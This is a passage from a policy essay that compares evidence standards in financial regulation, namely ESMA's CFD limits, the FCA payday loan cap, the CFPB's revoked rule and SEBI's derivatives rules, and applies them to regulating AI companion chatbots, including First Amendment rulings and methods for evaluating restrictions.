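ESMA, like SEBI, could count customers' losses without a comparison group. It did not have to prove that those customers would have been better off elsewhere. Some of them might have lost the same money betting on horses, or on warrants and turbo certificates, similar products that ESMA left out of the restriction and promised to watch.

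The restrictions lasted only three months unless ESMA renewed them. ESMA renewed and amended the CFD measure in October 2018 and kept it in force until national rules could replace it in the summer of 2019. By early 2020 nearly all national regulators had used their own powers against CFDs or binary options, and ESMA was asking for temporary measures to last up to 18 months, according to FIN.'s *ESMA reports on product intervention* (2020). EU legislators had by then lengthened the interval between reviews to six months, but a chatbot regulator would still learn little about a rare harm in that time.

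### Payday loans on either side of a cut-off

The FCA did more research than ESMA, although it had less to decide. Parliament had ordered it in 2013 to cap the cost of payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that people usually take for a few weeks, so the FCA only had to choose the level of the cap.

A lower cap makes loans cheaper, but lenders then turn away riskier applicants because the charges no longer cover the losses. The FCA therefore needed to know whether the people who lost access would suffer. It could not find out by comparing borrowers with everyone else, because people who apply for payday loans are usually short of money already.

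It used the lenders' credit scores instead. If a lender rejects everyone with a score below 500, an applicant with 501 gets the loan and one with 499 does not, though there is hardly any difference between them. If people just above the cutoff later miss more payments than people just below it, the loan is probably the reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

Some rejected applicants borrow from another lender, so the gap at the line understates the effect of a loan. The correction is

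effect of a loan = (change in the outcome at the cut-off) / (change in the share of people who get a loan)

In an invented example, people just above the line are 50 percentage points more likely to get a payday loan than people just below it, and 3 points more likely to miss a payment on another debt. The loan then raises the chance of a missed payment by 3 / 0.5 = 6 points among people whose borrowing depended on which side of the line they fell.

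The FCA found that payday loans made life worse for applicants near the cut-offs, who missed more payments on other debts and went over their overdraft limits more often. Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt used this method in a 2019 study in the *Review of Financial Studies* and found that a loan eased people's finances slightly at first, followed by a lasting rise in defaults.

This method provides no evidence about applicants with much better scores, which is normally a serious weakness. It mattered less here because the applicants near the cutoff were roughly the ones a cap would exclude.

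The FCA then modelled how many loans lenders would still make at different prices. From January 2015 it limited interest and fees to 0.8% of the loan per day and default charges to £15, and capped total charges at the amount borrowed. Someone who borrows £100 for 30 days and repays on time pays at most £24 in interest and fees. The FCA expected the cap to leave about 70,000 people, or 7% of borrowers, unable to get these loans, and thought they would probably be better off without them.

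In 2017 the FCA reviewed its cap on payday loans and left it unchanged. It estimated that 760,000 borrowers were saving a total of £150 million a year, and found no evidence that people turned down for payday loans were going to illegal moneylenders instead. Of those turned down, 63% thought they were better off as a result. Some of them may have been making the best of a refusal, and the FCA had also tightened other rules on payday lending in 2014, so the cap alone doesn't explain these results.

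A chatbot company could provide a similar comparison if it used a risk score to decide who gets a more restricted version. Users just above and just below the cut-off would be much alike, so researchers could compare their hospital records without withholding protection from anyone for an experiment. As with the loans, the result would apply only to users near the cut-off. The comparison would also need very many such users, because hospital treatment is much rarer than a missed payment.

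### The rule that the CFPB revoked

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has no authority under US law to cap interest rates. Instead, in October 2017, it declared that lenders acted unfairly and abusively if they made certain short-term loans without reasonably determining that the borrower could repay. Lenders could skip the full check on loans of up to $500 if they limited repeat borrowing and made the customer pay off the debt in stages.

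The CFPB was worried about people who took out one loan to pay off another. It found that borrowers renewed or replaced more than four in five payday loans within a month. Nearly one in four initial loans led to nine or more further loans.

Repeat borrowing was not enough to justify the rule. Under American law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. Much of the argument was about whether borrowers foresee a long debt, because those who do can avoid it.

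The main evidence was a survey by the law professor Ronald Mann, who asked customers of one lender when they expected to be out of debt. About 60% predicted the date to within two weeks. In 2017 the CFPB emphasised the customers whose predictions were badly wrong, especially those who borrowed for the longest.

In July 2020, under a new director, the CFPB revoked the checks before lenders had to carry them out. It argued that one survey of one lender's customers could not support a national rule, particularly a rule it expected to cost payday lenders about two-thirds of their revenue. The CFPB had originally asked whether borrowers could predict how long they themselves would be in debt, but it now thought it was enough for them to know that many people in their position stay in debt for a long time.

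The principle behind the CFPB's 2020 decision is reasonable. A regulator should have better evidence before it removes most of a market than before it adds a warning, because some people who are refused a loan can't pay the rent. But the CFPB also decided that gathering better evidence would not be worth the cost and delay. If a regulator requires stronger evidence but won't look for it, it has in effect decided to leave the product alone.

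Later research partly supports both the CFPB's critics and its defenders. *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim, Taubinsky and Zinman, 2022) found that payday borrowers estimated their chance of borrowing again at 70% on average, while the true figure was 74%, so they were much less naive than the CFPB assumed in its 2017 rule. But the paper's model suggests that limits on repeat borrowing could make people better off, and the CFPB had revoked such limits along with the checks.

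The ability-to-repay checks have not come back. Another part of the 2017 rule survived. It requires lenders to get new permission to try again after failing twice in a row to take a payment from someone's bank account. That part took effect on 30 March 2025 after a long court fight, but the CFPB had announced two days earlier that it would not prioritize enforcing it.

### Why the standards differed

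| | ESMA, 2018 | FCA, 2014 | CFPB, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Share of accounts that lost money | Comparison of similar people with and without a loan | Repeat borrowing, and a survey of borrowers' expectations |
| What the regulator had to show | A significant concern that other rules had not fixed | That the level of the cap was sensible | An injury that borrowers could not reasonably avoid |
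| Value it gave to access | Some for CFDs, none for binary options | High for most borrowers, doubtful for the riskiest | High |
| Result | Temporary limits and a temporary ban | A lasting cap, with a review | No ability-to-repay checks |

ESMA's evidence would probably have failed the CFPB's 2020 test. A loss rate of 80% does not show that customers misjudged the odds, and after a few years of compulsory warnings many of them must know the figure. But the CFPB's figures on repeat borrowing would probably have been enough for a regulator with ESMA's powers. The quality of the research therefore explains only part of the difference, because legislators had also required the three regulators to prove different things.

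The proof required should also depend on how severe the harm is. Most of the harm in these cases was financial. Someone who loses €1,600 can usually recover, and recovering from a €29,000 loss may take years, but suicide is irreversible. A regulator that accepts loss figures as grounds for limiting leverage seems to have little reason to demand much stronger proof before stopping a chatbot from encouraging self-harm.

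One way to set the standard is to compare the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a feature is harmful, *H* the harm done by wrongly allowing it, and *B* the benefit lost by wrongly restricting it. Restricting is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If wrongly allowing unprompted messages would be nine times as bad as wrongly stopping them, the regulator should stop them once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that they are harmful. If wrongly closing a companion service to adults would be as bad as wrongly leaving it open, the regulator should close it only if it thinks the service is more likely than not to be harmful.

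By this measure, the invented rule for unprompted messages was very strict. It applied only when the lower end of a 95% range passed a threshold, which roughly means being 97.5% sure that the true value was above it. That standard makes sense only if a wrongful restriction is 39 times as bad as a wrongful permission, and few people would say that about messages that users can turn back on. A regulator could require less confidence for small restrictions and keep the strict standard for closing whole services.

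*B* and *H* are still value judgements, and companies, parents and regulators will disagree about them. The financial cases at least suggest how to classify some features. Sexual role-play with minors is like a binary option, since it has no benefit worth protecting. A companion for adults is more like a payday loan in that some people rely on it, so the regulator should find out what happens to those who lose it.

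The CFPB's question about foresight is also useful for chatbots, but the answer depends on the user. An adult who pays for an AI companion presumably expects to grow fond of it. Few people could expect what Kirk and colleagues found, that friendly chatbots became less appealing over a month while users grew sadder about saying goodbye. A 13-year-old can't be expected to foresee much of this.

### When the product may be speech

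Because chatbots produce words, American lawmakers must also consider the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling reason and that the law is narrowly tailored to it. If the law regulates something else and affects speech only incidentally, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass.

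In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. California had studies linking the games to aggression, but the Court said that they showed correlation, not causation, that the effects were small, and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a comparison between this case and the lawsuits against chatbot companies. Most of the evidence about heavy chatbot use is also correlational, so a state that relied on it would probably lose under the same test.

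Nobody yet knows whether that test applies to chatbots. In Megan Garcia's case, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred the claims against it. In May 2025 the judge ruled that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. The judge allowed claims over defective design and failure to warn to proceed, treating the app as a product for those claims without deciding that it was one. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that the case then settled, so no appeal court ruled on the question.

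Bartholdi (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI output is protected because Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and because companies make expressive choices when they select training data and set a model's guardrails. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, also concludes that many outputs are protected. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, replies that a chatbot is an interactive service that responds to one person, not a public square, and that recent Supreme Court decisions leave room for age checks, parental oversight and transparency rules.

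The argument from users' rights seems the stronger of Bartholdi's two. If chatbot output had no protection, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor, and readers would lose out. But the argument supports protecting what a chatbot tells people much better than it supports protecting every feature of the product. A user who can ask a question at any time loses little information if the chatbot is not allowed to message first at midnight.

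### What judges have decided about similar laws

The closest comparable rulings mostly concern social media. Many are early decisions on whether to block a law while the case continues, so a later court could reverse them.

Judges have split over limits on minors' online access. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites in June 2025, and two months later let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while a lawsuit continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025). NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, has challenged many of these laws. In February 2026, a federal judge blocked Virginia's limit on the time minors can spend on social media without a parent's consent, according to *Court Hits Pause on Virginia's Social Media Restrictions for Minors*. That June, a judge in Nebraska blocked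 age checks and parental consent but left in place a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's posts and messages, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

Ohio won the same month in the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In Masnick and Gellis's *Netchoice stories*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick complains that the majority opened with pages of alarming stories about social media and ignored research that shows a more complicated picture. Masnick is a committed opponent of such laws, but if his complaint is fair, some judges are accepting much weaker evidence than the Supreme Court demanded for video games.

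Two rulings on features are especially relevant to a trigger. Arkansas banned social media companies from using designs, algorithms or features that they know can have harmful effects. A judge blocked the law in December 2025 because it covered too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). California's law targets one feature, the personalised feeds that platforms show to minors. In August 2026 a judge refused to block it, reasoning that such a feed is a "mirror" of the user's interests and not speech, according to Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026).

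The two cases came before different judges, so the contrast may not last. It still suggests that a legislature should name the feature it wants to restrict rather than ban anything harmful. A chatbot company could try to use the "mirror" argument in reverse, since a chatbot composes new sentences while a feed mostly selects other people's posts.

Judges may also be more willing to restrict an AI tool when the harm is obvious without a study, as it is with fake nude pictures of real people. In September 2026 a judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make sexualised images of people, and found that the balance of interests weighed heavily in the state's favour, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

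In another chatbot case, Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Companies are also challenging laws that aren't about companion chatbots. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI invoked the First Amendment to challenge a duty to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI systems.

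### Warnings in court

ESMA imposed a warning, seemingly the mildest possible restriction, alongside stronger measures. In the United States, compulsory warnings raise a separate difficulty because they force companies to speak. A federal judge blocked Colorado's requirement that social media companies tell minors about effects on their health, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). On 13 November 2026, NetChoice sued New York over warning labels on social media. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, says that the state is making websites deliver its messages.

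American courts more readily uphold rules that only require a business to disclose undisputed facts. ESMA's warning would have a good chance of being upheld, because a broker would struggle to call the percentage of losing accounts an opinion. A chatbot company could object to a similar figure for psychological harm, because the number depends so much on the detector. A reminder that the chatbot is not human is easier to defend as factual, though Campos-Castillo and Laestadius doubt that it helps anyone.

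### New York's law under the strict test

Parts of New York's chatbot law for minors look vulnerable to legal challenge. A rule against offering personal opinions restricts what a chatbot says, so a court that treated the output as speech would probably apply strict scrutiny. The state would then need evidence that chatbots' opinions harm children, and the law contains no findings about harm. Its ban on flattery is better supported, because Cheng and colleagues ran experiments on sycophancy, although they did not test children. A ban on promoting self-harm to minors is probably the easiest of the three to justify.

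A trigger based on a randomised trial would be easier to defend in court, because it would come with the causal evidence that California lacked in the video game case. Even so, a judge who accepted that a feature sends more teenagers to hospital could still find that a milder rule would have worked, such as letting parents turn the feature off. Temporary measures would be harder to defend, because they are meant to take effect before the proof is complete.

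New York could strengthen its case with carefully safeguarded trials on minors. But its law makes no exception for research, so the state may have banned the trials that would produce the evidence it would need in court.

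## Whether restrictions based on loss figures reduce harm

Even a well-supported restriction can fail. Customers may carry on as before, switch to another product, or leave for reasons unrelated to the rule, so a regulator has to measure losses again to find out whether the restriction worked. In August 2026 SEBI published two studies covering the first full financial year under its new derivatives rules.

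### The first full year under SEBI's rules

Patankar and Rath found that 87.7% of individual traders lost money in the 2026 financial year, down from 90.9% the year before. Total net losses fell by 18%, to 917 billion rupees (91,685 crore). The average loss across everyone in the sample, including those who made money, rose slightly.

| Financial year | Traders in the sample | Share who lost money | Total net loss (billion rupees) | Average net loss (rupees) |
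|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.27 million | 90.2% | 408 | 95,517 |
| 2023 | 5.84 million | 91.7% | 657 | 112,677 |
| 2024 | 8.63 million | 91.1% | 748 | 86,728 |
| 2025 | 9.81 million | 90.9% | 1,118 | 113,913 |
| 2026 | 7.86 million | 87.7% | 917 | 116,654 |

The 18% fall is measured from the 2025 financial year, but the first rules took effect during that year, in November 2024. Compared with 2024, the last full year without the rules, total losses in 2026 were 23% higher and the average loss was 35% higher, although there were 9% fewer traders. This doesn't mean that the rules made things worse, because much of the increase may have come in the months of the 2025 financial year before they began. But a regulator and its critics could each choose the baseline year that supports their case.

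### Fewer traders or smaller losses

The minister who reported these figures to Parliament gave both the number of traders and the average loss, according to IANS, so it is possible to work out how much each contributed to the fall:

- There were 1.95 million fewer traders. At the 2025 average of 113,913 rupees each, that reduces losses by about 222 billion rupees.
- The remaining 7.86 million lost 2,741 rupees more each on average, which adds about 22 billion.

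The result is a fall of about 200 billion rupees. By this calculation, the drop in the number of traders more than accounts for the fall.

Patankar and Rath also report that the total number of people trading on the two exchanges fell from 10.62 million to 8.75 million. The loss figures cover only customers of fifteen brokers. Dividing those customers' losses by the total number of traders on the exchanges would give an average loss of about 105,000 rupees in both years, and the increase would disappear.

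The arithmetic treats every trader who left as an average trader, and most of them weren't. Patankar and Rath separate people trading for the first time since the 2022 financial year from regular traders:

| | Traders, 2025 | Traders, 2026 | Average loss, 2025 (rupees) | Average loss, 2026 (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New traders | 3.50 million | 1.94 million | 64,348 | 58,620 |
| Regular traders | 6.31 million | 5.92 million | 141,384 | 135,716 |

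The average loss fell in both groups, and rose overall only because new traders, who lose much less each, went from 36% of all traders to 25%. If each group had kept its 2025 average, total losses in 2026 would have been about 962 billion rupees. The change in the number of traders in each group therefore explains a little over three-quarters of the fall in total losses, and smaller average losses within the groups explain the rest.

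More than half of the drop in traders came from those who turned over less than 100,000 rupees in the year, whose number fell from about 3.6 million to 2.5 million. But people in this group lost about 2,700 rupees each in 2026, so the departure of 1.1 million of them would have reduced total losses by only about 3 billion rupees. The number who turned over more than 10 million rupees rose slightly. Their share of all losses went from about 79% to 82%, which implies that their losses fell from roughly 880 billion rupees to 756 billion. Nearly two-thirds of the fall in losses therefore came from a group that had not shrunk. Its members may have changed from one year to the next, but from the minister's totals alone, heavy traders would seem not to have benefited.

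The result also depends on what counts as harm. The share of all traders who lost any money fell by about three percentage points. The share who lost more than 100,000 rupees rose from 18.7% to 20.1%, even though their number fell from 1.83 million to 1.58 million. When people with small losses leave, the share with large losses rises even if nobody who remains has lost more.

A chatbot regulator could easily run into the same problem. Suppose a restriction makes a companion app less fun, and half of its casual users leave. The rate of self-harm among the remaining users would probably rise, because they were already the more dependent ones. To avoid this, the regulator should follow everyone who used the app before the restriction, including those who have left.

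### Trading returned

Trading in index options, SEBI's main target, fell after the rules were introduced and then rose above its earlier level. Before the rules, all traders paid an average of 659 billion rupees a day in premiums. That fell to 548 billion between December 2024 and March 2025, then rose to 817 billion between October 2025 and March 2026. These figures include professional firms, but options turnover among individuals in the sample also grew by 16% in the 2026 financial year, even though their number was falling.

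A regulator's verdict could depend on the month it chose. Daily turnover was 21% below its November 2024 level in July 2025 but 87% above that level by March 2026.

SEBI had limited each exchange to weekly contracts on one index. Weekly contracts' share of index option turnover fell from 98% in October 2024 to 82% that December, then rose to about 97% as traders moved to the remaining weekly contracts. There is better evidence that the rules reduced expiry-day trading, which fell from 70% of index option turnover in the 2025 financial year to 59% in 2026, though three-quarters of turnover still came on the expiry day or the day before.

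### What else changed

IANS reported that SEBI's measures had "helped to reduce" losses, but in the quoted remarks the minister said only that losses fell after the measures. Patankar and Rath state that their analysis is descriptive and does not establish cause and effect.

There are good reasons to be cautious about attributing changes in Indian derivatives trading to the rules set by SEBI, the securities regulator. The government raised the tax on derivatives trades on 1 October 2024, seven weeks before the first rules took effect. The average tax per individual trader rose from about 5,000 rupees in the 2025 financial year to about 8,500 in 2026. That increase is larger than the entire rise in the average loss, which includes tax and other costs. The tax may also have persuaded some people to stop trading. SEBI added more rules in May 2025, so even if regulation had an effect, it would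 be hard to tell which rule caused it.

The number of traders had also begun to fall before the new rules. New entrants peaked at 4.31 million in the 2024 financial year, then fell to 3.43 million in 2025 and 2.08 million in 2026. Some of the 2026 decline would probably have happened without the rules.

The records allow a rough comparison because the tax applied to every equity derivative, while the rules that began in November 2024 were aimed mainly at index contracts. Between the quarter before the tax rise and the first quarter of 2025, the number of people trading index options fell by about 27%, compared with about 9% for stock options. The number trading index futures fell by 29%, compared with 10% for stock futures. The larger falls for index contracts are consistent with the rules having driven people away. But people who trade stock options may differ from those who bet on an index,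 and the number of people trading is a poor measure of how much they lost.

A trigger would also make it harder to tell whether a restriction works, because the regulator would act just after a bad reading. If a hundred equally safe chatbots each average 100 recorded cases of harm a year, about six of them will have more than 115 cases in a given year by luck alone, and those six will average about 120. If the regulator restricts them, they will probably return to about 100 the following year, even if the restriction does nothing. The regulator would see a fall of a sixth and might think its rule had worked. Chance matters much less in SEBI's data, which cover millions of people, but with a small companion app it could easily make an ineffective restriction look successful.

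### Who keeps trading after losing

SEBI's second study, on trading behaviour, used a random sample of 5,000 traders along with the brokers' data, according to TaxGuru's *SEBI Studies Retail Equity Derivatives Trading Trends FY25-FY26* (2026). The study found that nearly 97% of traders mostly bought options rather than selling them.

Outlook Money's *The Longer You Trade F&O, The More Likely You Are To Lose* reports that 90% to 92% of people who had lost money two years running and kept trading lost again in the third year, compared with 88% to 91% of all traders in those years. A losing record therefore made only a small difference to the odds. Similarly, 86% to 89% of the people who stopped trading had made a loss in the previous quarter, but about 85% of all quarterly results were losses, so a single losing quarter is a weak sign that someone is about to quit.

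About 88% of traders who lost more than a million rupees between the 2022 and 2024 financial years traded again in the next two years, compared with only 53% to 55% of those who had gained or lost less than 100,000 rupees. Under 5% of the big losers made a profit in the later period. SEBI warns that the link between past losses and continued trading is an association. Big winners were just as likely to carry on, so the figures may partly reflect how committed both groups were to trading.

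A rule that makes a product less convenient or more expensive to start using will tend to put off people with little at stake, while the people suffering most of the harm stay. In the 2025 and 2026 financial years, the 13% of traders who turned over more than 10 million rupees but held shares worth less than 100,000 rupees accounted for 52% of losses. In Business Standard, Narayan finds "some encouragement" in the new figures but still doubts that such trading is appropriate for small individual traders.

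Something similar may happen with chatbots. If a company has to put a warning and a two-minute delay before every companion chat, someone who chats for amusement may give up, while someone who depends on the chatbot will probably wait.

### Studies with a comparison group

In October 2010, the American derivatives regulator capped leverage for retail currency traders at 50 to 1 on major currencies and 20 to 1 on others. European regulators imposed no such cap at the time. Heimer and Simsek (2017), in *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?*, used this difference to estimate what the cap had done. Their method, known as difference-in-differences, is to calculate

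effect = (change among American traders) − (change among European traders)

If American trading fell by 30% and European trading fell by 10%, the method would attribute the difference of 20 percentage points to the cap. A quiet month in the currency markets would affect both groups and cancel out. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the cap. Heimer and Simsek checked that trading in the two groups had moved together before the cap, and that the method found no effect when they pretended the cap had started on other dates.

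In 2010, US regulators capped the leverage available to retail currency traders. "Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?" (Heimer and Simsek, 2019) found that the cap reduced monthly trading volume by 23%. Before the cap, the American traders who used the most leverage were losing an average of 44% a month. The cap improved their monthly returns by 18 percentage points, which cut their losses by about 40%. The result is more convincing because traders who used little leverage, and whom the cap would hardly have affected, saw no significant change.

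The regulator announced its plan in January 2010, nine months before the cap took effect. The announcement attracted attention but had no significant effect on trading volume, demand for leverage or returns. Heimer and Simsek take this as evidence that a binding limit works better than a warning. SEBI's experience after its first risk disclosures is consistent with that view.

The traders in the sample had linked their brokerage accounts to a social network for traders, so they may not be typical. But the sample had nearly equal numbers of Americans and Europeans, and the two groups had traded similarly before the cap.

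Researchers differ somewhat on why the capped traders did better. Heimer and Simsek attribute most of the improvement to lower trading costs, because people traded less and did not seem to pick better trades. Heimer and Imas, in *Doing Less with More*, argue that leverage lets people put off admitting a loss. They found that capped traders became more willing to close losing positions, and they reproduced the result in an experimental market. A regulator can use the cap without knowing which explanation is right, but the answer would matter to anyone applying the idea to chatbots, say by limiting hours of use. The idea might carry over if the cap works by reducing exposure, but probably not if it works by making people face their losses.

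### Australia's limits on CFDs

In March 2021, Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, restricted contracts for difference much as ESMA had. Retail customers lost a net A$22 million in the first three months, compared with an earlier average of A$372 million a quarter.

The fall over six months was nearly as large, with average quarterly losses down 91% to A$33 million, according to InvestorDaily. ASIC also counted 51% fewer loss-making accounts, so the net loss per losing account fell by about 80%. In that respect the Australian result looks better than India's, where the average loss hardly changed.

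ASIC credited its order with the improvement and extended it for five years. But it had no comparison group like Heimer and Simsek's Europeans, and the quarters before the order probably included some of the market turmoil of the pandemic's first year, so a calmer market could have reduced losses without any new rule. Still, a 91% fall is very large, and the rules directly prevented some of the outcomes ASIC was counting, such as customers owing more than their accounts held, so the order probably caused a good part of the fall.

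Some of the improvement may not have lasted. According to Patankar and Rath, ASIC later reported that retail CFD investors lost more than A$458 million in the 2024 financial year. This averages about A$115 million a quarter, which is more than three times the quarterly figure for the first six months but less than a third of the average before the order. The comparison holds only if ASIC calculated both totals the same way.

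It also reported that 68% of these investors lost money that year. Before the FCA intervened in Britain, it found that 82% of CFD clients lost money. These percentages come from different countries and different samples, so the gap between them does not measure what either regulator achieved. The share of customers who lose money is also a poor test of a cap on leverage. Someone who would have lost A$10,000 without the cap and loses A$500 with it is much better off, but is counted as losing money in both cases.

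### Where the customers go

A restriction may push people into something worse. A currency trader might open an account with an offshore broker that still offers leverage of 500 to 1, and an Indian who can no longer afford the larger index contracts might turn to cryptocurrency or online gambling. SEBI recorded about 4.6 million people who traded derivatives in the 2025 financial year but not in 2026. It can't tell from its trading records which of them stopped speculating altogether and which moved to unlicensed foreign websites.

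SEBI checked whether people who had lost money on derivatives ended up owning shares. At the end of the 2026 financial year, 77% of the about 11 million people who lost money between the 2022 and 2024 financial years held shares worth less than a quarter of their losses, Outlook Money reports. SEBI notes that this comparison excludes their other assets, debts and income. The comparison therefore cannot show whether people who gave up derivatives moved to other forms of speculation.

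The amount of switching that would cancel out a restriction is easy to calculate. Suppose a companion chatbot causes 100 extra cases of self-harm a year among 100,000 teenagers, and a regulator closes it to them. If 30% move to an unregulated chatbot that is twice as dangerous, they will suffer 60 extra cases there. The regulator's records for the closed product will show 100 cases prevented, but the true figure is 40. In general, the restriction does more harm than good once

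share who switch × relative danger of the new product > 1

In this example, that happens if more than half of the teenagers switch. If the alternative is no more dangerous than the original, the benefit falls to zero only if all of them switch. The calculation leaves out any harm from losing the original companion.

Switching is probably easier with chatbots than with derivatives. A trader has to move money to a new broker, while a teenager can open another app in a minute or download a model that no company controls. General assistants such as ChatGPT also make it hard to decide which products a restriction should cover, because a user who loses access to a companion app may continue the same conversations in a product sold for homework. A regulator that counts harm only among companion apps would miss any harm from those conversations.

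### Nine months of Britain's child safety duties

The nearest online equivalent of SEBI's re-count comes from Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act. In autumn 2026 it reported that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the Act's child safety duties took effect, according to the chair's summary in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026).

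Witnesses who had worked on the Act gave the committee different explanations. Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible when the government first proposed the law, suggested that online harms were multiplying, so a steady level of exposure might mean that the rules were preventing a rise. Wright also thought that Ofcom was not using all the power the Act gave it. Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped to devise the Act's approach, said that the codes had taken time to arrive and enforcement was only beginning. Damian Collins, who chaired Parliament's scrutiny of the draft bill, blamed Ofcom's reading of the Act. Collins thought that the law requires companies to look for illegal content before anyone complains, and that Ofcom does not interpret it that way.

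These explanations call for different responses. If Woods is right, Parliament should wait. If Collins is right, waiting won't help, because companies have not been told to do what the Act requires. If harms are growing, the duties may already be working but need to be stronger. Comparing one figure from before the duties with one from after doesn't show which explanation is right.

Separate records of what companies did would help distinguish weak codes from poor compliance. If exposure fell only on platforms that changed their recommendations, the duty probably works and the problem is compliance. If exposure was unchanged even on platforms that followed the codes closely, the codes need revision. Ofcom measures exposure rather than injury, so even a large fall would not show whether fewer children had been harmed.

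### What an AI regulator should record before it acts

An AI regulator would have to make several of these choices before its order took effect. For the unprompted messages in the invented rule, it might list everyone aged 18 to 24 who used the chatbot in the previous twelve months and count hospital treatment for self-harm among all of them, including those who later stopped using it. It should also publish the date on which it will judge the result. SEBI's turnover figures suggest that it should check the result repeatedly for at least a year or two.

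The regulator also needs monthly figures from well before the order to see whether harm was already falling. If one year's harm figure triggered the order, that year should not be the only baseline. The regulator could measure the same harm again in a fresh sample, or use the average of several years.

A comparison group is harder to arrange after a restriction takes effect. If the regulator has no randomised trial, it could introduce the restriction in a randomly chosen half of the country's regions six months before the rest. Suppose cases fall from 500 to 420 per 100,000 users in the first regions and from 500 to 460 in the others. The estimated effect of the restriction is then a reduction of 40 cases per 100,000, half the 80 that the regulator would have estimated from the first regions alone. Delaying the rule leaves some people unprotected for longer, so this method suits only features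 whose harm is still in doubt.

The regulator should introduce one major change at a time where it can, and record when each company actually made it. It could use test accounts to check every week whether the messages have stopped. Otherwise a disappointing result could mean either that the rule didn't work or that companies ignored it.

Detecting whether users switch to other chatbots after a restriction order would require asking a sample of users which chatbots they use and for how long, then asking the same people the same questions after the order. The first round has to come before the order because people who have lost a companion chatbot may not remember accurately how much they used it. The survey should also ask about loneliness and sources of support, since a restriction can reduce self-harm in one group while leaving another worse off in ways that hospitals do not record.

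Milder measures should also be tested. In NISM's *The minds inside a derivatives account* (2026), a blog post from an institute that SEBI founded, Rachana Baid proposes that brokers show customers their own profit or loss at every log-in and let them set annual loss limits. She thinks traders ignore the warning that nine in ten lose money because each assumes it applies to other people. She wants SEBI to run randomised trials of these ideas before making any of them compulsory, and SEBI already has the data and broker relationships needed for the trials. A chatbot company could run a similar trial by showing a random half of its users how many hours they spent talking to their companion last month.

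## Whether features can be limited to the users they suit

Most restrictions also affect people who were never at risk. In the same post for NISM, Baid proposes that brokers test first-time traders and relax the limits on their trading in stages. An AI regulator could try something similar by keeping a feature open to the people it suits and closing it to others. The company would then have to tell the two groups apart, often using only what they type.

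### What suitability could mean for a chatbot

A broker judges whether an investment suits a customer by asking about their goals, savings and experience. Judging whether a chatbot suits someone would involve asking what they want from it and whether they have vulnerabilities such as youth, isolation or some mental illnesses. The closest equivalent to savings is probably the friends, relatives or therapist the person could turn to if the chatbot gave bad advice or disappeared.

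The same feature can suit one person and endanger another:

- Long memory saves someone with a chronic illness from explaining it again every day. It could also carry a delusion from one conversation into the next.
- Romantic role-play may comfort a widowed adult, but it is never suitable for a 13-year-old.
- Unprompted messages help someone who asked for a reminder to take medicine. They make things harder for someone who is trying to spend less time on the app.

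Suitability can also change quickly. Someone who was well when they opened an account in March may be manic by June, so a single check at sign-up is not enough.

A simpler option would be an appropriateness test, such as a short quiz that checks whether users know that a chatbot is not a person and sometimes invents facts. But many of the users most at risk would pass if Campos-Castillo and Laestadius are right that people become attached to chatbots while knowing what they are.

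### A product, a feature or a group of users

A rule can limit access to a whole product, to one feature or for one group of users:

| What the rule limits | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A product | Only adults may use companion apps | People also use general assistants as companions |
| A feature | Romantic role-play stays off until a user turns it on | The users most at risk may turn it on |
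| A group | Under-18s get a restricted version | The company has to identify them |

JCOTS, a research agency of Virginia's legislature, took up chatbots again after two bills failed in 2026, its analyst Kira Allmann told Hendrix (2026) in *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*. JCOTS concluded that separating companion chatbots from general ones is "not meaningful from a policy standpoint", because the risks come from the underlying models and from design features that both kinds share. In a British survey it cites, 79% of teenagers had used an AI companion, and their preferred one was ChatGPT. In an American survey, 59% of teenagers used ChatGPT and only 9% used Character.AI. A rule that covered only companion apps would miss most of the conversations teenagers have with chatbots.

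The distinction between general assistants and companion chatbots helps predict how a chatbot responds to a crisis. In a test cited by JCOTS, researchers posed as adolescents in crisis to 25 chatbots. General assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots. A regulator could test each chatbot instead of relying on its label. JCOTS suggests something similar, exempting chatbots that demonstrate good safeguards or cannot remember earlier conversations.

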